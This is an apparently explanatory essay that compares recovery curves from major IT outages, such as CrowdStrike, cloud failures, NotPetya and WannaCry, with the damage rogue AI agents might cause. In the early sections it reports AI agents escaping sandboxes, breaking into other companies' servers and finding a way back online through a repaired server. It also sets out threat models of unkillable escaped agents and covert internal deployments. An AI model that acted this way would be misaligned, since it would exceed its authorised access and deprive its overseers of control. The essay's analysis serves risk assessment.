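# What recovery times from major IT outages imply for damage by rogue AI agents

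## What could past outages tell us about rogue AI agents?

A major IT outage is a failure in which many computers, or a few that many organisations rely on, stop working at once. Some outages start with a mistake, such as a faulty software update, and others with an attack that destroys data or locks it up for ransom. Airlines, hospitals, banks and governments have all had outages, and recovery has taken anywhere from hours to months. By 2026, AI systems had begun breaking into computer networks without their developers' permission. Past outages can help us judge how much harm such systems could do by disabling computers, and there are few other records to use.

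The hopeful inference from those records is that damage by rogue AI agents would be limited, because people would restore service as they have after past outages. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, but service came back. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident* uses a similar precedent to answer the fear that AI agents will upend digital life. It says "we've faced similar surprises before" and cites the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that infected a tenth of the machines on the internet in 1988. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, puts the yearly cost of today's cyberattacks in the trillions of dollars and still calls it "largely manageable", because defenders keep finding and patching weaknesses. The inference has much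 in its favor, since it rests on what technicians, nurses and airline staff managed to do and needs no forecast of AI capabilities. It also has a plausible mechanism, which is that the wider an outage is, the more people drop their other work to end it.

People who hold the opposing view argue that past outages ended because nothing was working to prolong them. A faulty update doesn't change while technicians remove it, and every machine they repair stays repaired, so they can estimate when they will finish. An attacker that watches the repair can make that estimate useless by breaking back into repaired machines, going after the backups, or moving to a new target while everyone is busy with the old one. It may also be impossible to shut down. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life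 Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, says of an AI system that moves to hardware outside its developer's control, "They can't unplug you." Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to Franzen's *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (2026). If this view is right, past recoveries measure how long people need to clean up after something that has already stopped, and are a poor guide to how long recovery would take while an agent is still attacking.

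The two camps disagree less than they appear to. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) classes fully autonomous military hacking agents as a catastrophic risk, but its remedies include resilient infrastructure and non-digital backups to limit the damage, which would be pointless if nothing could ever be restored. The disagreement is over whether repairs would outpace new damage. Past outages provide some evidence on that, though its quality is very uneven.

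### What a rogue AI agent is

Scientific American defines an AI agent as a model connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on its own. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in computer networks which its developer or operator did not authorise and may be unable to stop at once. For example, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and ran for two and a half hours before it was stopped.

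The definition leaves out motive. Some researchers dislike the word "rogue" because it suggests a machine with plans of its own. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside badly secured test environments. He may well be right. An agent's motive makes little difference to a hospital when its records system goes down, but it does affect how long the system stays down. An agent looking for the answers to a test has no particular reason to keep a hospital offline, while an agent whose task is sabotage does.

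Sourbut separates four kinds of rogue activity, and they bear on outages in different ways.

**Breaking in** means gaining access to other people's computers without permission. Human criminals do it every day, and AI agents have now done it too. In the most prominent case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Breaking in is the only kind an agent needs to cause an outage somewhere else.

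**Breaking out** means escaping a test environment, or "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer meant to keep an agent's actions away from the outside world. This has also happened. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had to escape their sandbox before they could break into Hugging Face. Scientific American also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet while attempting a cybersecurity challenge.

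In a **lasting escape**, Aguirre's scenario, an agent would run on machines its developer does not control and so cannot switch off. In October 2026, Sourbut still considered this hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

**Infiltration from inside** would mean that agents a company has deployed in its own systems use their position for purposes it has not approved. Sourbut also counts this as hypothetical, though some evidence suggests that agents may already be capable of it. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that such agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to set up a small rogue deployment, in which agents keep working on their own and nobody at the company knows about it.

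So far, people have observed AI agents doing things that could start an outage, but the things that would make one hard to end are still only forecast. These are lasting escape, which would leave nobody able to switch the agent off, and infiltration, which would put the agent among those making the repairs. The case against resilience relies heavily on both, so anyone who thinks they are far off should find the hopeful inference much more convincing than someone who expects them next year.

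### Recovery time and the recovery curve

Comparing outages requires a clear definition of "recovered", a word that news reports use loosely. A recovery curve shows the share of normal service available at each moment from the failure to full restoration. Researchers who study power grids and water systems usually call it a resilience curve. *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* (Poulin and Kane, 2021), a review of 273 publications, traces it to a 2003 paper by Bruneau and colleagues. In its original form, service drops at once and then climbs back in a roughly straight line, so the lost service forms a triangle on the graph.

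*p*(*t*) is the share of normal service available at time *t* after an outage starts. Recovery time is how long *p*(*t*) takes to reach a stated share. The share has to be stated because recovery to 99% can take days longer than recovery to 50%.

An invented example shows how much room this leaves. A company has 1,000 computers. A faulty update reaches 600 of them before the supplier withdraws it, 80 minutes after the first machine failed. From then on no further machine fails, and the supplier can truthfully announce that it fixed the problem in 80 minutes. But the 600 machines still will not start, and a technician has to visit each one. The company has five technicians, each of whom can repair 24 machines a day, which makes 120 a day between them and five days for the lot. Leaving aside the first 80 minutes, the curve runs as follows:

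| Days of repair | Computers working | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 40% |
| 1 | 520 | 52% |
| 2.5 | 700 | 70% |
| 4 | 880 | 88% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% |

The supplier fixed the cause of this outage in 80 minutes, but the company took five days to get all its computers working again. Quoting the supplier's figure as the recovery time makes the outage look about ninety times shorter than it was for the last person to get a working computer. Quoting only the five days exaggerates how long most machines were down, since 70% were back halfway through that period.

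The same curve also gives the total service lost, which is the area between the curve and the 100% line, or the integral of 1 − *p*(*t*). Here it is half of 60% times five days, or one and a half days of the company's full work. A company that lost every computer for a day and a half and then recovered them all at once would have the same total, though few managers would consider the two outages equivalent. Such differences are why Poulin and Kane cite several warnings against summarizing a whole curve with one number.

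Poulin and Kane group the measures that could go on the vertical axis into availability (how much of the system works), productivity (how much service it delivers, usually relative to demand) and quality (how good that service is, as with waiting times in a hospital). These measures can differ widely. Suppose the company is an airline and the 600 failed machines include every check-in desk. Availability never falls below 40%, but the number of passengers checked in falls to zero. IT departments tend to report availability, but passengers care about productivity and quality.

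The smooth climb in the table is also an idealisation. Poulin and Kane point out that service can fall again during recovery and may never be fully restored. These are complications after a faulty update, but they would be the main concern with an attacker that comes back. "The time until 70% of service is back" would then also have to require that service stays at or above that level.

Averaging recovery curves can also mislead. If two more invented outages are both total, and one lasts two days and the other twenty, their average curve sits at 50% from day two to day twenty, a level of service that neither organisation ever had. Poulin and Kane warn of fundamental flaws in reducing a set of curves to one "expected" course, and their warning applies to claims about the typical recovery from an IT failure. In *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?*, Eisenberg,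 Alderson and Seager question how well the curve itself measures resilience, and attribute its popularity to its fit with established definitions of risk and with emergency practice. It is still the clearest way to compare outages, provided that each comparison specifies which service and which share of it.

### Choosing the right comparison

Reasoning from a reference class means judging a new case by the record of similar past cases. A family planning a new kitchen will usually get a better estimate of how long it will take by asking how long their neighbours' kitchens took than by adding up the steps in the builder's plan, because the neighbours' figures include delays that nobody foresaw. Recovery times from past outages likewise reflect lost passwords, backups that failed to load and staff who kept working with pen and paper.

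Every event belongs to many classes, and predictions vary with the class used. An outage caused by a rogue AI agent would be an IT outage, an intrusion by an intelligent attacker, and a containment failure at an AI company, of which only a handful are on record. Philosophers of probability call the difficulty of choosing between classes the reference-class problem, and they have no agreed solution to it. We can, however, list the ways past cases may differ from an outage caused by a rogue agent, and consider whether each difference would change the recovery. Three differences stand out.

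First, the causes differ. A faulty update is a single fault that its supplier can identify and withdraw, while an agent can search for several weaknesses and use them together. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because a computer that will not start needs the same work from a technician whatever stopped it, and many past outages were deliberate attacks rather than accidents.

Past outages are a poorer guide to the scale of damage rogue agents could do. In every one, a large part of the world's computers kept working and people used them to make repairs, so there is no record of a recovery without that help. Security professionals disagree about whether rogue agents could cause an outage that took it away. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel said that agents could do harm worldwide by breaking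 into just a handful of popular software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, also a security firm, considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Both could be right, since an outage can affect every part of the world and still leave some computers working.

The inference from past outages to rogue AI agents depends above all on the remaining difference, which is whether the cause responds to repair. In a one-off failure, it does not. An adaptive attacker observes the repair and changes its methods or targets, and if it disables machines as fast as technicians repair them, service never fully recovers. Human attackers have adapted in this way for decades, so past attacks provide some evidence about this. There is also at least one small piece of evidence about AI agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face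 incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents knocked out an internal server through the volume of their activity. The company rebuilt the server and tightened access, but on the date OpenAI gives for the rebuild, the agents had found a way back to the internet through it. They were not trying to keep the server down, so this is evidence that agents can get around a repair, but not that they would try to stop one.

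At least one difference between rogue AI agents and the causes of past outages favours resilience. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an AI swarm needs models and computing power to keep going, which ordinary networks of hijacked devices do not. If the model is commercial, its provider can cut the swarm off. A wiper, malware that destroys data or leaves machines unable to start, needs no such outside support once it has run.

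### Which harms the comparison covers

Recovery records are relevant to lost service, such as grounded flights or failed payments, to lost data, and to harm to people who depend on the service, especially patients. Some lost data may never be recovered, in which case the recovery curve levels off below 100%. For harm to people, the curve measures only how long they were exposed to danger, and restoring the service does not reverse deaths that occurred during the outage.

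The comparison with outages doesn't cover theft, espionage or help with building weapons, because restoring computers doesn't undo them. OpenAI states that the July 2026 events did not affect the functionality or availability of its products, so a recovery curve for those products would have stayed at 100% throughout the days when its agents were collecting another company's passwords and private data.

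## How long did recovery take when software failed by accident?

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to computers running its security software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Many of them crashed again each time someone restarted them. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but the repairs went on for more than a week.

### The CrowdStrike failure, step by step

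CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. The company updates the sensors with small files that describe new attack techniques. These files contain data rather than code. Before this failure, CrowdStrike did not release them in stages, so a faulty file could reach customers everywhere before anyone noticed the fault.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of fields. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of description with 21 fields, but the code that filled in those fields supplied only 20 values. The tests missed the error because they used a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The first files sent to customers had the same wildcard. On 19 July a new file required a specific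 match in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, went past the end of the list into other memory, and crashed.

When an ordinary program makes this kind of error, it closes and the user can reopen it. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one bad read crashes the whole computer. CrowdStrike has that part load early in start-up so that it is already running when any malware starts. On 19 July, this meant that a restarted computer would read the same file and crash again, often before it could download a corrected version.

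CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that were off during that time were safe. Macs and Linux machines were also safe because they do not use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

The withdrawal did very little for computers already stuck in the crash loop. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start each one in safe mode, a stripped-down form of Windows, and delete the faulty file. This takes a few minutes on a laptop with its owner present, but much longer on a departure screen bolted to an airport wall or a server in a locked room in another city. Many companies also encrypt their disks, and the repair could then require a 48-digit recovery key. Some companies had stored these keys on servers that had also crashed.

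Microsoft had not caused the failure, but it sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published scripts to speed up the manual work. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gives the count of 8.5 million affected machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was far larger than that share suggests because CrowdStrike's customers included so many airlines, banks and hospitals.

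### What "97% restored" measured

On 25 July, six days after the crash, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, announced that more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online. CrowdStrike later reported that by the afternoon of 29 July, nearly eleven days after the crash, the number online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is hard to distinguish from a full recovery.

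Both percentages are shares of all Windows sensors, including those on computers that never crashed, so they make the repair look further along than it was. If a share *f* of all sensors went down and a share *s* is now online, the share of crashed machines that are back is 1 − (1 − *s*)/*f*. With 97% of sensors online, technicians would have repaired 94% of the crashed machines if half of all sensors had gone down, but only 70% if a tenth had.

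We can't tell from CrowdStrike's figures which of these is closer, but we can calculate a lower limit. The company had at least 8.5 million Windows sensors, since that many crashed, and 3% of 8.5 million is about 250,000. So probably at least 250,000 computers, minus the usual weekly variation, were still offline after six days.

Even so, the curve supports the hopeful inference fairly well. Millions of machines needed someone's attention, and people who had not planned for such an outage got nearly all of them running in under two weeks. But a count of connected sensors measures availability rather than productivity, so researchers later studied hospital services separately. The count also doesn't show how severely one airline was disrupted that week.

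### Why Delta took five days

American, United and Delta all used CrowdStrike, and the fault hit them at the same time. American was close to its normal schedule by Saturday, the day after the crash. United was still warning passengers of delays that morning, according to GeekWire, and took roughly the weekend to recover. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Part of the difference was the amount of repair work. Delta said more than half of its IT systems ran on Windows, and its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. But the airline was still cancelling flights after many of its computers were working again. By Delta's account, the main obstacle was its crew-tracking tool, which could not keep up with the number of changes it had to process. A plane can't leave without pilots and cabin crew who are in the right city, qualified for that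 aircraft and within their legal working hours. After a day of cancellations, Delta no longer had reliable information on where its crews were.

An invented example shows how recovery can take much longer than the original fault. A crew desk can handle 100 reassignments an hour and normally receives 90. The desk goes down for six hours, and 540 requests pile up. When it reopens, 90 new requests still arrive every hour, so it can clear only ten old ones an hour. Clearing the backlog takes 54 hours, nine times as long as the outage. In general, if work arrives at a rate λ and the desk can do it at a rate μ, the backlog from an outage of length *D* takes λ*D*/(μ − λ) to clear. A desk that normally ran at half its capacity would catch up in six hours after the same outage.

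The formula assumes that all the work waits and that new work arrives at the usual rate. The second assumption is too optimistic for an airline, because each further cancellation leaves another crew in the wrong place and adds to the backlog.

Delta and its suppliers disagree about who was responsible for the delay. In August 2024, Microsoft's lawyers wrote that Delta, unlike its competitors, had apparently not modernised its IT. Delta replied that it had spent billions of dollars on IT, and it sued CrowdStrike that October. The comparison with American and United suggests that something particular to Delta prolonged the outage. It doesn't show that newer systems would have kept up, since any crew-tracking tool will fall behind if there are enough changes.

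In a filing with the US securities regulator, Delta reported $380 million in lost revenue and $170 million in extra expenses, mostly for passenger compensation and crew. It saved about $50 million on fuel, so its loss was about $500 million. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, identified which of the 500 largest US companies relied on CrowdStrike and modelled the business each would lose. It estimated $5.4 billion in direct losses, excluding Microsoft, of which about $860 million fell on airlines. Delta's own figure is well over half of the airline total, so a model like this may be roughly right for an industry but far off for a single company if that company takes five days to recover and its rivals take two. The $5.4 billion also excludes smaller companies, governments and everyone outside the United States, so it is not the worldwide cost, though people sometimes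 quote it that way.

### Four cloud failures in 2025

A cloud provider rents out computing power on machines it runs itself, so its engineers can usually send a fix to all of them remotely. Four large providers had serious outages in or shortly before the second half of 2025, and all published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

**Google Cloud** failed on 12 June. Google had added code to the system that checks whether each incoming request is allowed, and the code could not handle a policy with blank fields. When such a policy entered the database, it spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the checking system in every region. Google's engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes of the start, they had switched off the faulty code everywhere. Most regions then recovered fairly quickly, but the largest, in Iowa, took about two hours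 and 40 minutes because its servers all restarted together and overloaded the database they depended on. Some customers had backlogs for another hour or more.

**Amazon's Virginia region** failed late on 19 October, Pacific time. Two automated programs were updating the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services use. One had fallen behind and wrote an outdated entry over a newer one. The other then deleted the outdated entry in a routine clean-up. This left the database with no address, so other software could not find it. Amazon's engineers traced the problem in 50 minutes and restored the address in just over two and a half hours.

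The outage continued after the database came back. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them, and it then tried to reconnect to all of them at once. It was so slow that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue, which slowed it further. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually cut back the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, but customers could not launch new virtual machines normally until about 14 hours after the outage began. A few data warehouses were still down the next night, about 28 hours in.

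**Microsoft Azure** failed on 29 October through Front Door, a service that directs traffic to websites and applications. Two different versions of Microsoft's software processed a customer's settings and produced data that crashed Front Door's servers. The servers didn't crash immediately, so the settings passed the automatic safety checks and spread everywhere. Microsoft began restoring an earlier configuration after about two hours and had sent it worldwide after nearly three. It then brought traffic back gradually to avoid overloading the first servers to recover, and declared the outage over after eight hours and 24 minutes.

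**Cloudflare**, which carries and protects the traffic of a large share of the world's websites, failed on 18 November. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its systems use to recognise automated traffic, which put the file over the size limit of the software that read it. Diagnosis was slow because Cloudflare generated the file afresh every five minutes and at first only some versions were bad, so the network kept failing and recovering. Engineers suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, went down by coincidence. They took more than two hours to identify the real cause and stopped the bad files after about three hours. Most traffic was flowing within minutes of that, and everything was back to normal after five hours and 46 minutes.

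### November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large systems failed within a week. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received 6.4 million US reports in seven days, four times the usual number (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*).

The largest outage was Microsoft's, which cut off email for people in more than 70 countries. Microsoft's engineers had unknowingly introduced a defect in July, and it did no visible damage for months. On 12 November, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three ordinary events coincided: planned maintenance reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service moved onto the servers that handle email connections, and North America reached its daily peak. Under the extra load, the defect made servers stop responding, and the system automatically sent their traffic to other servers. Redistributing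 traffic works when a few servers fail independently, but here the others had the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft put the length of the whole disruption at 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026).

About four hours after Microsoft's email recovered, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost control of its network. A technician from the contractor L3Harris was connecting a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a change from copper to fibre. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a first attempt had failed on 21 October and that the fibre line had a fault nobody had noticed. On 13 November the technician forced the change through, which set off what Bedford called "a firestorm" of signals (NPR, *FAA head details causes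 behind November national ground stop*, 2026). The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, and 17 of the 22 centres that control traffic between airports became unstable.

The FAA halted departures nationwide. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. and air traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. The network settled after L3Harris blocked two sites, El Dorado and a radar installation in Amarillo, Texas. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, 9,082 of them at major carriers according to Silverman (2026), in *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop*. The FAA cautions that the halt did not directly cause every cancellation. Even so, a failure of under five hours in a system every airline needs may have caused more cancellations than Delta had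 in five days.

Blocking two sites is a small job, so finding them probably took most of the time. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also argued that L3Harris was too slow to locate the problem (Funk, 2026, *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*). Duffy had an obvious interest in blaming the contractor, but he also admitted to senators that the FAA's oversight had fallen short (ABC News, 2026, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*).

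The other failures that week were shorter or affected fewer people. At JPMorgan Chase, a software bug delayed some transactions on Monday 16 November, and the bank said processing was back to normal later that day. Apple had trouble with its payment and storage services on Tuesday after a faulty internal update.

After outages at four well-known organisations in one week, people looked for a common cause. Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations rushing to patch software flaws, which AI tools now find faster than companies can fix them. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, thought the timing was mostly coincidence, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had no evidence of a link or of a malicious actor. The published causes fit Giles's view better. The FAA was replacing old cable, and Microsoft's defect had been in place since July, although Microsoft's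 "planned maintenance" could have included patching.

Giles also told Gioino that large outages have become less common since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years, and that most are "fairly self-contained and remedied quite quickly". Slightly more than once a week, a single company draws over 50,000 US reports on Downdetector in a day. The outages described here are therefore among the worst of many, and a typical one would end sooner.

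| Outage | Cause | Recovery, counted from the start |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty data file crashed Windows | File withdrawn: 78 min. 97% of sensors online: 6 days. About 99%: 11 days |
| Delta, same fault | Crashed computers, then lost track of crews | Large-scale cancellations ended: 5 days |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Blank fields crashed the request checks | Faulty code off: 40 min. Largest region working: 2 h 40 min |
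| Amazon, October 2025 | Clashing programs deleted a database's address | Address restored: just over 2.5 h. Normal launches of virtual machines: 14 h |
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | Incompatible settings crashed traffic servers | Good settings sent out: nearly 3 h. Outage over: 8 h 24 min |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file exceeded a fixed limit | Most traffic back: just over 3 h. All systems normal: 5 h 46 min |
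| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Hidden defect under heavy load | Disruption over: 23 h 50 min |
| FAA, November 2026 | Router installation flooded the network | Air traffic resumed: 4 h 45 min |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 2026 | Software bug delayed transactions | Normal processing: same day |

### What set the pace

The biggest gap in the table is between repairs that engineers could make remotely and repairs that needed someone at each machine. Google's engineers reached every region in 40 minutes. CrowdStrike's fix was simpler than Google's, but how fast it spread depended on how many people each customer could spare to apply it. Modern IT failures last hours when the failed machines can still receive instructions, as in the cloud outages that dominate recent news. If a rogue agent left computers unable to start, CrowdStrike's recovery curve would be a better guide than those outages,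 even if the agent did nothing afterwards.

Backlogs explain most of the remaining difference in recovery times. Amazon's engineers fixed the original fault in under three hours, but its effects lasted more than four times as long. Cloudflare had little backlog, and most of its traffic returned within minutes of the fix. The length of an outage therefore depends heavily on how much spare capacity the system had beforehand, which outsiders rarely know.

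In several cases the failure also disabled tools that people needed for the repair. Google could not post its first public notice for almost an hour because its status page depended on the systems that were down. Many Azure customers could not open the website where they manage their services until Microsoft routed it around Front Door. Cloudflare's customers had trouble logging in to switch to another provider because the login page used a Cloudflare security check. The providers could still recover because in each case their own engineers had another way in. Recovery would have taken longer without that access, and nobody was trying to block it.

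Diagnosis took from ten minutes at Google to more than two hours at Cloudflare, but the FAA's case shows that recovery may require little diagnosis. L3Harris restored the network by cutting off the sources of the flood, which worked because the flood kept coming from the same two places. Weeks after flights resumed, the parties still disagreed about the cause: Duffy blamed a wrong router configuration, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and the manufacturer maintained that its device had worked as the installer set it up.

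Nearly all of these repairs also relied on intact data or an earlier working configuration. CrowdStrike's customers deleted one file and still had their data, and Microsoft and Cloudflare restored earlier configurations. Workday, which runs payroll and personnel software for large employers, had a harder problem in the same November week. A fault in its disaster-recovery environment, the duplicate system a company keeps for emergencies, left customers' live data inconsistent. According to a notice cited by EconoTimes, Workday put every customer on the affected group of servers into maintenance while it investigated.

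## How long did recovery take when data were destroyed?

On 27 June 2017, computers at the Danish shipping company Maersk began restarting by themselves and then would not start at all. Malware called NotPetya had made their disks unreadable, so technicians could not fix them by deleting one file, as was possible after the later CrowdStrike failure. Maersk had to reinstall its systems and restore its data from whatever copies had survived. Its chairman said this took ten days, while its former security chief said the business took three months to recover fully. Both can be right, since a company can have its systems running again long before it has caught up with its work.

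### How NotPetya spread

Many companies doing business in Ukraine filed their taxes there with an accounting program called M.E.Doc. *Analysis of TeleBots’ cunning backdoor* (2017), by the security company ESET, describes a backdoor that the attackers had hidden in one of the program's legitimate modules. They also used stolen login details to redirect M.E.Doc's update server to a machine of their own, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*. Customers therefore got the malware from a supplier they trusted. Ukrainian police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone.

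NotPetya was a worm that spread by itself inside a company's network. It exploited a Windows flaw using a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and that was leaked in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but *Cyberattack* (Wesley, Dau and Roth, 2019), a teaching case on Maersk, explains that stolen passwords made it easy to infect patched computers as well. One large Ukrainian bank lost its whole network in 45 seconds. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that the worm reached Maersk because a single computer in the company's Ukrainian operation had M.E.Doc installed.

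NotPetya looked like ransomware because it encrypted the disk and demanded $300 for the key, but the attackers had set up no working way for victims to pay or receive the key. Loeb (2017) reports that IBM researchers classed it as a wiper because it lacked an adequate way to restore what it had encrypted. ESET judged that the attackers wanted to cause damage and did all they could to make decryption unlikely. According to Fortune (2018), Britain and the United States blamed Russia in February 2018, which Russia denied, and the White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack.

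Adam Banks, who ran security at Maersk, recalls that Microsoft broke the encryption, but only for one device at a time (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO*, 2025). Maersk had about 65,000 devices, so Banks chose to rebuild them. Other accounts usually say that nobody could reverse the encryption.

### Maersk's recovery

Maersk's administrators took nearly half an hour to realise what was happening and hours more to shut the network down. By then only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked, Banks said. Email and office phones were down, and staff coordinated through WhatsApp and their own phones.

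Maersk had good backups of its data, made every few days and kept offline. These were isolated backups, meaning that nobody could change or delete them from the network they protected. But the index to the backups was on an infected server, and Maersk had no isolated backup of its Active Directory, the Windows system that records every user and computer and controls who can use what. Without Active Directory, staff could not log in to restored machines.

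Maersk kept a full copy of the directory on each of 150 servers around the world and counted on the others if one failed. But NotPetya hit them all at once, just as the defect in Microsoft's email system in November 2026 affected the servers meant to take over.

One copy survived because a power cut had taken its server offline. According to Wesley and colleagues, the server was in Ghana. Nobody in that office had a British visa, so an employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who took it to London. Banks recalls the power cut happening in Lagos and the company jet collecting the drive there. The two accounts may describe the same journey, and in both the drive made the rebuild possible.

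Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in January 2018 that after the NotPetya attack the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days (ITPro, *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). He thought this would normally take six months.

Those machines had working software again after ten days, but most of Maersk's recovery came after that. On 25 July, four weeks after the attack, Maersk told customers that most of its global applications were running. It had only just restored its online form for short-term quotes and was still clearing a backlog. Deloitte, a contractor that helped with the work, says in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that rebuilding all of Maersk's IT systems took five weeks. Banks's figure of three months is for getting the whole business fully back online.

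Maersk's freight volume is better evidence of resilience than its ten-day recovery. While the company was working essentially without IT, its volume fell by only 20%, according to CIO Dive. Its ships had mostly been disconnected from the network and could sail without it. On land, customers who stayed with Maersk often had to stick notes on packages and track them in spreadsheets. In recovery-curve terms, availability was close to zero while productivity was still about 80%. Some terminals fared much worse than the average. Maersk closed its terminal in Los Angeles, and more than 800 trucks queued outside its terminal in New Jersey until police sent drivers away.

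Even the cost to Maersk is uncertain. The company put it at up to $300 million, while the 2025 account puts it at $700 million, not counting any lost revenue.

### Merck's losses and the $10 billion total

NotPetya temporarily stopped production at the American drug company Merck. Merck reported that the attack cost it about $260 million in sales in 2017. Nearly half of that, about $125 million, fell in the fourth quarter, which began more than three months after the attack. These figures don't show when Merck repaired its computers, because a drug company can sell from stock while its factories are down and run short after they reopen.

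Merck also borrowed doses of Gardasil 9, a vaccine against a virus that causes cancer, from a US government stockpile. Merck attributed the borrowing, which reduced third-quarter sales by about $240 million, partly to the shutdown and partly to high demand. According to its 2018 results, it was still replacing doses that year. Patients may hardly have noticed, because the government had a reserve. Merck's *2017 Form 10-K* gives total sales of $40.1 billion, so the $260 million was under 1% of a year's sales.

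People usually put NotPetya's worldwide cost at about $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature for the basis of such totals and found only one study that explained its method, by Crosignani and colleagues. That study added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine, which came to $1.8 billion, and estimated that businesses further down those companies' supply chains lost $7.3 billion in revenue, for a total of $9.1 billion. About four-fifths of the total is therefore an estimate of lost revenue at companies that depended on the victims.

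The total could be too low because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections were. It could also be too high because it counts sales that moved to competitors as losses. Halstead and Righetti made a second estimate from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack had cost 0.5% of the country's output. This gave only $2.6 billion, but they trust it less. Ten billion dollars is a reasonable order of magnitude for the damage, though nobody measured it.

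### The accident that stopped WannaCry

In May 2017, the month before NotPetya, a worm called WannaCry used the same leaked tool to infect about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. Before encrypting a computer, the worm checked whether a certain nonsense web address led to a live page, and went ahead only if it didn't. A security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed the address and registered it. After that, most newly infected computers could reach the page, so the worm left their files alone. It continued more slowly where computers couldn't reach the page, for example because a firewall blocked the address.

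Nobody outside the group behind WannaCry knows why they included the check. Hutchins has pointed to signs that the worm got out slightly earlier than they intended. The security firm Kryptos Logic claimed that the check prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections, so a version without it could have done far more damage.

WannaCry is weak evidence for resilience. Finding its kill switch within hours took skill, but was possible only because the attackers had left one. Registering the web address that activated it didn't decrypt any files, so victims whose files were already locked still had to restore them from backups, if they had any.

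### Destruction without a worm

A fire can require the same repair work as a cyberattack, even though it does not spread through a network or steal passwords. On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which housed hundreds of the South Korean government's computer systems. State auditors later found that two unlicensed subcontractors had been moving batteries without fully cutting the power, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

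At first officials counted 647 stopped systems. They corrected this to 709 after they had restored the internal system they used for managing the others, as The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reports. For almost two weeks, the government did not know exactly what it had lost. Successive announcements give an unusually complete recovery curve:

| Date | Days since the fire | Share of the 709 systems back |
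|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | 6 | 16% |
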